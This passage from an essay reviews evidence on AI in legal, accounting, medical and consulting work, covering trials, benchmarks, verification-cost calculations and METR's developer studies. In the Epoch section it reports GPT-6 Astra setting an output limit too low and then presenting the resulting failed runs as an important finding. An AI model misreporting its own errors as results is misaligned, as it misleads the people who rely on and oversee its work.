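| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

No task's grade rose by a full step on the grading scale with the model. The model saved the least time on the client memo, the closest of the four tasks to actual advice. The memo was also the only task whose grade fell, though by just 0.07. A complaint or contract follows a standard form that appears thousands of times in a model's training data, but a memo has to apply the law to one client's facts.

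Choi and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on what AI can do for lawyers. They reason that models were improving, firms were getting specialised legal tools, and practising lawyers would have months to learn what the students learned in hours. The later trials support the first two points. But the students were novices, and weaker students gained the most in quality on the tasks where GPT-4 was useful, so experienced lawyers might gain less.

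### Law students with better tools

Schwarcz and another team later tested two newer kinds of tool. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. In October and early November 2024, 127 second- and third-year students at Minnesota and Michigan did six tasks, including a persuasive letter, a contract and the analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two with neither (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

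*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time both tools also significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Reasoning models deepened the legal analysis, and students using Vincent AI introduced no more hallucinations than students working without AI. The paper states that the companies behind the tools gave free access but no money, and that the two law schools and two law firms funded the study.

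The productivity figures need some unpacking. Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the trial's entry in a public registry, define productivity as the quality mark divided by the minutes spent. Law professors gave marks from 1 to 7, and the students reported their own times. Suppose a letter earns a 4.0 after 60 minutes without AI and a 4.4 after 44 minutes with it:

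(4.4 / 44) ÷ (4.0 / 60) = 1.5.

If productivity is quality divided by time, a letter that is 10% better and takes 27% less time to write represents a 50% gain. That seems a fair description, but the same formula gives equal scores to a letter that earns a 2 after 20 minutes and one that earns a 6 after an hour, which no client would consider equal. Such ratios also exaggerate large gains, because a student who finishes very quickly gets an enormous score that pulls up the average.

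There is some sign of this in the 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, whose figures differ from the published ones. It puts the gain with o1-preview at between 34% and 140%. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the preprint's largest improvement in quality with that model was about 28% and its largest saving of time was also 28%. Even if both had happened on the same task, they would give

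1.28 / 0.72 = 1.78,

a gain of 78%. A few very fast students probably explain much of the rest. The researchers also registered their measures in December 2024, a month after the students had finished. Registration gives the best protection against choosing a flattering measure when it comes before the data.

The time savings and better marks are still convincing, since they appeared with both tools and on most tasks. In the preprint, both tools made the work clearer, better organised and more professional, but the evidence that they made it more accurate was mixed. The gains were concentrated in litigation tasks and did not extend to drafting a non-disclosure agreement, although contract drafting had been GPT-4's best task in the 2023 trial. The results could differ because the contracts or the graders were different, but neither experiment is enough to show that AI is good at contracts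 in general.

All of these participants were students with no client to interview, no supervisor to satisfy and no liability for a mistake. Schwarcz himself writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. He thinks newer tools are changing this. Some trials with software developers found that AI slowed experienced people down, which is a reason to test his view on practising lawyers before accepting it.

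### A tool that makes checking easy

A 2026 trial found a clear gain in accuracy on legal work, probably due in large part to the design of the tool. In a huge number of US debt cases, the person sued never responds, and the creditor wins by default after meeting a list of legal requirements. Staff attorneys in the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements, and a case file averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim that was too old, and another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

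The researchers built an assistant that uses language models to check a file against seven such requirements. For each one, it gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting lines in the file, so the reviewer can look at the evidence and decide. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where a reviewer would otherwise have to search through many pages, with up to 62% fewer errors and 34% less time.

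Here the researchers had established the right answers beforehand, by a majority vote of three trained annotators, so a better writing style couldn't raise anyone's score. The students also had more time than court staff do, which makes the comparison strict. But it is a limited guide to consulting, because every answer is somewhere in the file and the court, unlike the heat-pump company, has a fixed list of requirements.

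The comparison with other tools suggests that pointing people to evidence helps more than giving them explanations. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI that highlighted the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same material improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite research in which a model's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations, which resembles what happened to the BCG cyborgs. An adviser choosing a tool should probably care more about whether it opens the source at the right page than about how persuasive its explanations are.

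### Accountants and doctors

The accounting data come from real firms but have a different weakness. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) studied 79 small and mid-sized firms in collaboration with a company that sells AI-based accounting software. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), reports that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients each week. They moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks. Their ledgers were 12% more detailed, and they closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

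Those results come from real clients and real books, unlike those of the law trials. But the accountants were not randomly assigned the software, and busy, well-organised ones may be the first to adopt it. An accountant who supports 55% more clients in the same hours has to spend 35% less time on each, which is a lot to attribute to software that shifted 8.5% of the working week. Some of the gap between users and non-users probably existed before the software arrived.

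The two clearest trials are in medicine, where the cases have known answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, access to a mostly accurate model raised doctors' scores by seven to ten points. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors in half of the recommendations lowered scores by 14 points. If the errors did not affect the other half of the cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each case with bad advice.

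Together, the two trials reproduce the BCG pattern among doctors, whose performance improves a little with good model answers and falls by more with bad ones. The comparison is rough because part of that fall comes from good advice the doctors missed, and a current product would normally give far less bad advice.

### Who gains most?

Economists such as Agrawal and colleagues left open whether models narrow or widen the gap between weak and strong advisers. Many people consider it settled that models narrow the gap, largely because of a working paper on consultants at BCG. One Useful Thing reports that the consultants who did worst on the baseline task improved by 43% when they got GPT-4. The better half improved by 17%, according to the working paper.

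Part of that difference is probably due to chance, because people who do badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, with or without AI. One extra point on the baseline task went with only about 0.17 extra points on the shoe tasks, so the "weak" half must have included many good consultants who happened to do badly the first time. Both halves gained, and the weaker half probably gained more, but the real difference is likely smaller than the one between 43% and 17%.

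Other studies have mixed results on who gains from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues review research in which less skilled customer-support workers gained from it and skilled ones hardly did, and in which the best law students got worse exam results with it. Among small business owners in Kenya, however, strong performers benefited from a model's advice and weak ones ended up worse off. In accounting, seniors gained more than juniors. According to Stanford's business school, where Choi teaches, the seniors stepped in when the software reported low confidence in an entry, while juniors often accepted such entries.

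Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, argue that the usual measures of ability miss the skill that matters. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to teach themselves how language models work, for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos and friends. All took an exam before and after.

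The ChatGPT group did better on average, but the gains varied widely. Students gained a great deal if they were good at asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining their requests, a skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Those with little of this skill gained hardly anything or even did worse. University grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would benefit.

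The idea is plausible, but the experiment's results are hard to apply to consulting. The students rated their own competence, which people judge poorly. The exam was also about language models, so students who were good at questioning them may have found it easier for that reason alone. And it measured what the students had learned rather than the quality of finished work, which is what a client pays for.

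Still, the finding helps explain why the other results disagree. When the model's answer is good enough to hand in, as in BCG's shoe tasks, the weakest people gain the most because they can hand it in too. But if someone has to decide which parts of the answer to keep, as with the Kenyan owners and the flagged ledger entries, the gains go to those who can tell good advice from bad. Most consulting projects contain both kinds of work. A junior on the heat-pump study would catch up with the partner on the slides but fall further behind in judging whether 5% of buyers is realistic.

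Anand and Idan also gave some of the novices a map of the topics to cover and the order in which to study them, and these students' results varied less. A consultancy could similarly give juniors a list of what the model's draft has to contain and which source each figure has to come from. That wouldn't teach them judgement, but it would make it harder to hand in the first plausible answer.

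## How well do models do the work alone, and what does the expert then add?

In the trials with consultants, lawyers and doctors, a person was always responsible for the result. Testing the model alone shows how much of the quality came from the model, and so what the adviser still contributes. Several organisations now do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way, and four of these benchmarks use work that somebody would pay for.

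### Four tests of models working alone

OpenAI built the broadest one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. Within them they chose 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, including lawyers and accountants. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a written request, often some files, and a finished document that took a professional about seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation then rank the professional's document against the model's without knowing which is which. (Some may have guessed, since xAI's model Grok occasionally called itself Grok.)

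In the first round, in 2025, experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest score of any model. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of these tests for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Newer models would probably score higher.

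Two experts who compared the same documents agreed only 71% of the time. If each expert picks the better document with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, so p = about 0.82.

On that simplified view, which ignores ties, a model that was always better would win only 82% of comparisons, and one that was always worse would win 18%. A score of 74% is therefore 8 points below the maximum rather than 26.

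APEX-Agents is narrower, covering investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. An agent gets a request and a simulated office computer without web access, where the files it needs are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects. A task takes professionals about two hours. For each consulting task, an experienced consultant writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Brand and Burnham report that a language model checks the answers against this rubric.

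In one sample task, the agent reads a market-share chart and a customer file for a company called Brightpath, and must calculate three numbers correctly to pass. One has to be rounded down, so an answer of 4.8 fails because the rubric says 4. According to Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 80.0% of the consulting tasks on its first attempt by September 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 77.5%. The best score across all three fields was 30% in February, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5%. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test, since Mercor has issued a version 1.1. On a separate accounting benchmark, the best agent scores 61.8%.

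Mercor says that exact rounding and formatting are what agents find hardest. Its own figures suggest that the failures go deeper. Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% when it got partial credit for each criterion it met. If *x* is the average share of criteria it met on the tasks it failed, then

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × x = 0.847, so x = about 0.24.

An agent whose only mistake in the Brightpath task was in the rounding would have met two of the three criteria. But when Opus 5.5 failed, it usually got most of the answer wrong.

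The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, a data company that helped create the index. Most are visual, such as floor plans, 3D models and advertising videos. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

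When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI's test comes closest to the daily work of a consultancy, because it consists of jobs that Epoch's own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of new research. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new hire would get, and had one attempt at each task without help. Epoch scored the results against what it expects of employees,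 with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that a month later Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

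Hong found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from October. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A consultant who made the same error would be presenting a flaw in the method to the client as a finding about the market.

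| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Full request and the relevant files | Expert rates the work at least equal to a professional's | 74% of comparisons (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents, consulting | Full request, with relevant and irrelevant files | Every item on the rubric is right | 80% of tasks (Opus 5.5, September 2026) |
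| Remote Labor Index | The client's brief and files | Judges rate the work at least equal to the freelancer's | 41.3% of projects (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Roughly what a new hire gets | The work meets the full standard for an employee | No tasks, with an average of 82% of the standard (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from the tests' different passing standards. Fable 5.2 can meet 82% of Epoch's standard and still pass nothing, because an employee's work has to be right throughout. GDPval requires only that the model's document be at least as good as one person's, so a model can win with a report that a demanding client would send back. Epoch's standard is strict, since human employees also get their first drafts back with corrections. Epoch's list of tasks also changes. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch dropped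 a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, its results will keep showing models failing the remaining ones.

The tests also differ in how much of the thinking the task writer has already done. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell with less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people. In a GDPval version of the heat-pump study, the model would be told to assume that the client wins 5% of buyers and asked for the size of the Polish market. It would probably get the answer right, but the consultant's hardest work was deciding on the 5%.

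Subject matter explains much of the Remote Labor Index's lower score. Fable 5's engagement ring had crude prongs, for example, but that flaw isn't evidence of how well it would do tax work. Project length is a less likely explanation, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. The 41% rate should therefore be little comfort to advisers, especially as it was 2.5% thirteen months earlier.

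One result from that index does matter to advisers, though. A client wanted floor plans and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface detail. Judges could see this only by opening the 3D file. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.25%. APEX-Agents also uses a model for marking, but that model only has to compare a number with the right answer, which is far easier.

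Most of the organisations behind these tests have something to sell. OpenAI ran GDPval but ranked a competitor's model first, which makes favouritism less of a worry. Anthropic published the figure for its own Fable 5.2. Mercor, which offers companies the services of experienced consultants, says on its results page that senior consultants still outperform agents on integrated analysis, but gives no score for consultants. Epoch doesn't sell models, but its judges were assessing whether a machine could do their own jobs, so they aren't neutral either.

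Epoch's trial is probably the best guide for a consultancy deciding what to delegate, because its tasks come with an office's files and expectations. The APEX-Agents score is more relevant to narrower work, where someone has already worked out which three numbers the client needs.

### Contracts professors and their peers

None of the four tests focuses on legal judgement, where there is often no single right answer. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a study dated May 2026, dealt with this by asking the experts which answer they would rather give. According to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, sixteen US professors who taught contracts from the same casebook wrote the kind of questions first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose forty, ranging from what a case decided to hypothetical disputes and policy.

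Each professor wrote short answers to colleagues' questions, generally without looking anything up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could draw on the casebook. The professors then saw unlabelled answers in pairs and chose the one in each pair that they would rather give to a student.

In 2,918 comparisons, sixteen law professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about three-quarters of the time, and each of the sixteen preferred the models overall. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with the professors and NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook, won 74.8%, so that access didn't help. Gemini still won 74% of the time on hypothetical disputes, where students have to apply the law to new facts. The professors flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, for example because they could mislead, compared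 with about 3.5% of the models' answers.

The researchers checked whether the professors were rewarding good prose. Length, structure, clarity and confident tone explained only part of the models' advantage. That makes the result stronger evidence than the BCG memo scores, where readers liked well-written memos that recommended the wrong brand. But the professors were still judging by preference, so a shared blind spot would not show up.

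The conditions also put the professors at a disadvantage, because they couldn't look up the case before answering, as a lawyer billing a client can. Their answers were closer to what a lawyer says when a client phones with a quick question, and for that kind of advice the client might do better with the model. The professors' results also varied widely, from one who won 3% of comparisons against the models to one who won 51%. A client hiring an adviser usually doesn't know how good that adviser is.

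### Does a person improve on the model?

If models do so well alone, we might hope that a person working with a model will do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments. They made two comparisons that people often confuse.

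On average, people working with an AI did clearly better than people working alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results usually vary). But these pairs did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly in 81% of pictures, the AI in 73%, and the two together in 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at deciding when to trust the AI.

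The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so very few used anything like a current language model. Most asked people to make a decision, and only about a tenth of the results came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The pairs did better on those creative tasks.

Newer medical trials with language models have had similar results. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, October 2024), 50 US doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved more with a customised model, but the model alone still scored higher than the doctors using it, so adding a doctor brought no measurable gain.

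In the BCG brand case, consultants were less accurate with GPT-4 than without it, so the pair again did worse than one of its members, this time the person. A pair can therefore fail when the person overrules the model's good answers or accepts its bad ones. None of these experiments, medical or business, let the person find out something that the model couldn't.

### When the expert's edits make the work worse

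Advisers who use models usually edit the draft before it goes to the client, and they assume that this improves it. Whether it does depends on how good the draft was. Suppose a draft makes 100 separate points, and the editor finds and fixes 60% of the wrong ones but also spoils 5% of the right ones. If the model got 80 points right, the edits add

20 × 0.60 − 80 × 0.05 = 8 correct points.

If a better model gets 95 right, the same editor with the same skill changes the total by

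5 × 0.60 − 95 × 0.05 = −1.75.

The editor starts to make the work worse once the model gets more than about 92% of the points right, because there are fewer errors left to find and more good work to damage.

The augmentation argument fails on a task like that. The adviser and the model have become substitutes, and the client pays for an hour of editing that makes the report slightly worse. But the calculation counts all errors equally. An editor who worsens five minor phrases but notices that the Polish subsidy ended last year has still earned the fee.

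The kind of edit an adviser makes therefore matters more than the amount of editing. Edits are likely to help when they draw on information the model didn't have, such as an installer's remark or a document that contradicts the draft. Changing the text only to bring it closer to how the adviser would have written it may make it worse, and the contracts professors' verdict on their colleagues suggests that it often does. A firm could test this on its own work with GDPval's method, by giving a colleague the raw and edited drafts without labels and asking which they would send.

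In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) describes a different kind of human input. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something enjoyable. He found the first version accurate but "joyless", and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model gave confident readings that ignored what Auden had said. Mollick told the model what was wrong instead of rewriting anything, and it fixed each problem in minutes, but it had not found any of them on its own. This is one person's trial, and he had early access to the model, but the result fits what Hong found at Epoch. Models can now do most of the work and still be poor judges of whether the result is good, so for now an expert may add more by rejecting a draft and explaining why than by polishing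 it.

### What the tests leave out

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index give the model one fixed request and grade the result. Real clients often ask the wrong question. The heat-pump maker wants to know whether to enter Poland, but an adviser might discover that its real problem is that nobody there can repair its pumps. Clients pay partly for help finding the right question, though models can do some of this too. When Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it compared 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments. It then proposed selling early news of park and water projects to equipment salespeople. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students. He ended the test before the model tried to run the business, so nobody knows whether customers would have paid.

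Advisers can also learn things that no test includes. A wholesaler may tell a consultant over lunch that a competitor is about to leave the market, but would never write it in an email. Such facts become more valuable as models get better at analysis, because everyone else's model will have access to the same public documents.

Somebody must then get the client to accept the advice. Advisers can tell the chairman in person that his cousin shouldn't get the distribution contract, and be believed because they have worked with the company for ten years. They can't claim to write more persuasively than a model, given how readers scored the BCG memos.

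The tests also don't measure responsibility, because a wrong answer only lowers the model's score. A client can sue an adviser, and some clients would pay for that right even if the adviser changed nothing in the report. But that makes the adviser an insurer, whose fee should depend on the risk, not on how long the report would once have taken to write.

Nobody has graded human advisers on these four things, which advisers often say people will always do better, and some are surely bad at all four. A fair test would give an adviser and an agent the same vague client, let both ask questions, and judge their advice by what happened to the company, which for a factory in Poland would take years.

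## How much of the time saved survives checking and correction?

Benchmarks grade a document as soon as the model finishes it. An adviser also has to make sure the document is right before a client relies on it, which reduces the time saved. The invented 100-hour engagement shrank to 60 hours only because the example ignored checking. If the team spent 20 hours verifying the model's research and 10 more repairing it, the saving would fall from 40 hours to 10. The net productivity gain is what remains after subtracting the time spent on prompting, verification and correction, and the losses from errors that nobody caught.

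### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that in legal practice the time saved is often negligible once checking is included. Yuvaraj notes that models generate statements without determining whether they are true, and that users usually can't see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers owe courts honesty and are responsible for everything they file, so they have to check all of it. The more they entrust to a model, the more a mistake can harm the client, so the need for checking grows along with the efficiency.

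Winders calls this a hypothesis in a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts. But he sets a demanding standard for verification, which Above the Law quotes: lawyers must check a model's output for completeness and relevance as well as accuracy. Confirming that a cited case exists takes a minute, but finding out whether the model left out a better one means searching again, so Winders thinks proper verification amounts to redoing the research.

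A practising lawyer replied in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published on the Canadian legal site Slaw, that Yuvaraj measured nothing. He has no time-and-motion study and no data showing that cases found by a model take longer to check than cases found another way. The critic also objects that he treats different tasks as if they were the same. His 28-page paper is mostly about court work and gives one paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. Firms adopt these tools for parts of a file, so a tool that is bad at research may still be useful for a first draft. Lawyers already check their juniors' memos, and the critic adds that many litigators cite cases they have never read.

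Another lawyer answered in the comments that checking invented material is a different kind of work, because it can take a long time to be sure that a case doesn't exist. The lawyer added that much of the work is finding what the model omitted.

The critic is right that Yuvaraj has no measurements, but the reply has none either. It assumes that a draft of "say 60% quality" saves meaningful time, and that figure is a guess. The complaint about unlike tasks is more useful, and Law Journal Newsletters (2026) also separates low-stakes tasks, which need little checking, from core legal work, which needs a lot. If that distinction is right, the paradox holds for only some tasks, and we need to know which.

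### When does checking cancel the gain?

Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, expresses the paradox as efficiency gains minus verification costs. This leaves out time spent correcting errors, errors that checking misses, and errors that advisers make without a model. A fuller calculation would count all of these in hours of the adviser's time.

Without a model, the task takes *T* hours. There is a probability *q* that an error gets past the adviser, which causes a loss worth *L* hours. At €100 an hour, for example, a loss of €10,000 is worth 100 hours. With a model, the adviser spends *G* hours on prompting and *V* hours on checking. The draft contains a fault with probability *p*. Checking misses a share *m* of these faults, each of which costs *L*, and the adviser spends *R* hours repairing each fault that the check catches. Then

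Gain = (T + qL) − [G + V + p(1 − m)R + pmL].

Suppose a memo takes 10 hours unaided, with a 2% chance of a serious error. Prompting takes an hour, the model's draft is faulty 30% of the time, and a repair takes 6 hours. The adviser checks lightly for 3 hours and misses one fault in ten. If a missed error costs 100 hours, the gain is

(10 + 0.02 × 100) − [1 + 3 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 6 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 100] = 12 − 8.6 = 3.4 hours.

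A full check takes 8 hours and misses one fault in fifty. The table gives the gain for both kinds of check and two sizes of loss.

| | A missed error costs 100 hours | A missed error costs 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Light check (3 hours, misses 10% of faults) | +3.4 hours | −0.6 hours |
| Full check (8 hours, misses 2% of faults) | +0.6 hours | +6.2 hours |

Yuvaraj's paradox appears in two of the four cells, so it is not a general rule. A lawyer who checks a low-stakes memo as thoroughly as a court filing saves almost no time, and one who checks a court filing lightly does slightly worse than without the model.

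Rearranging the formula shows what decides the sign:

Gain = [T − G − V − p(1 − m)R] + (q − pm) × L.

The square bracket is the working time saved. The other term is the change in the risk of letting an error through, multiplied by the hours lost if one does get through. When that loss would be small, the net saving depends mainly on working time, so *V* matters most. For larger losses, it depends mainly on whether *pm*, the chance that a faulty draft gets past the check, is smaller than *q*, the chance that the adviser would have made an error alone. With the light check, *pm* is 3% and *q* is 2%, so each extra 100 hours of possible loss reduces the net saving by one hour. With the full check, *pm* is 0.6%, so each extra 100 hours increases the net saving by 1.4 hours. On these figures, the light check is better if a missed error would lose less than about 214 hours, and the full check is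 better above that.

The 6.2-hour gain comes entirely from fewer errors, because the adviser works longer with the model (10.8 hours) than without it (10 hours). This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since an unaided adviser with so much at stake could also check for longer. If three more hours of checking halved the unaided error rate, the advantage would shrink to 4.2 hours.

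### How many errors does a check miss?

The invented 30% for faulty drafts is in line with some published figures. Yuvaraj cites a study in which legal research tools gave false or invented information between 17% and 33% of the time. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a test on Indian contract law, the rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%, on questions that involved recent changes to the statutes. Those rates apply to single answers, and a memo contains many. If each of ten points in a memo has a 3.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

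1 − 0.965¹⁰ = 30%.

The critic on Slaw objects that Yuvaraj treats the technology as unchanging, and better models would change the result. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 30% to 10%, the light check with 500 hours at stake would go from a loss of 0.6 hours to a gain of 10.5. But people may also check less carefully when drafts are usually right. If the adviser then missed 30% of the faults instead of 10%, the gain would fall to 0.6 hours.

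The net time saved depends heavily on the share of faults that a check misses, which is the figure firms are least likely to know. The full check in the invented example catches 98% of them. If it caught only 90%, the gain of 6.2 hours would become a loss of 5.6 hours. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, most people who submitted a trained model had missed the agent's made-up data, although they were in a hurry. A firm could measure its own rate by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

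Reviewers also find it hard to know when to stop. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, who points out that people can usually tell when they have finished writing something. Someone checking a model's draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. The article's headline, that errors are "erasing any productivity gains", goes further than Feigh's point.

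In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 estimate on accountants, expects AI to speed up work where errors do little harm and people can easily test the output. Where mistakes can do serious harm and correctness is hard to observe, he expects certifying the work to become the slow part. Much expert advice is work of this second kind.

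### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The best measurements of time come from software. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, whom it paid $150 an hour. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers listed 246 real tasks they already planned to do. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

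The tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, although the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

METR's trial is especially useful here because programmers recorded their time until another developer had reviewed the change and they had made the corrections. The trial therefore compared the time for unaided work with the total time for prompting, checking and repair. The projects have strict standards, so few flawed changes got through in either group to distort the comparison.

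Checking alone does not explain the slowdown, though. Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they spent time prompting for and reading a lot of code that they threw away. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the programmers' expertise contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. An adviser writing to a client of ten years also has unwritten knowledge that the AI lacks.

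Sixteen programmers are a small sample, and the models they used are far behind today's. Becker and colleagues warn that their result is weak evidence about unfamiliar or newly started projects, where they would expect AI to help more. The gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured times is probably the more durable finding. They had recorded their own time on each task and were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A consultant who says that a model saves an hour a day is relying on the same kind of impression.

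### Later trials and the problem of people who won't stop using AI

METR started a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It produced these estimates of the change in time when programmers could use AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original programmers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
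| Newly recruited programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later groups were faster with AI, but both of their confidence intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say the new data are unreliable, mainly because programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

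The choice of which tasks to submit probably hides part of the benefit in METR's trial. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of their tasks and saves no time on the rest. If the programmer submits only the rest, the trial will find no effect. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off other participants, and programmers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

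TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the figures and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large benefit. The programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, but their predictions cannot make up for the tasks that never entered the trial.

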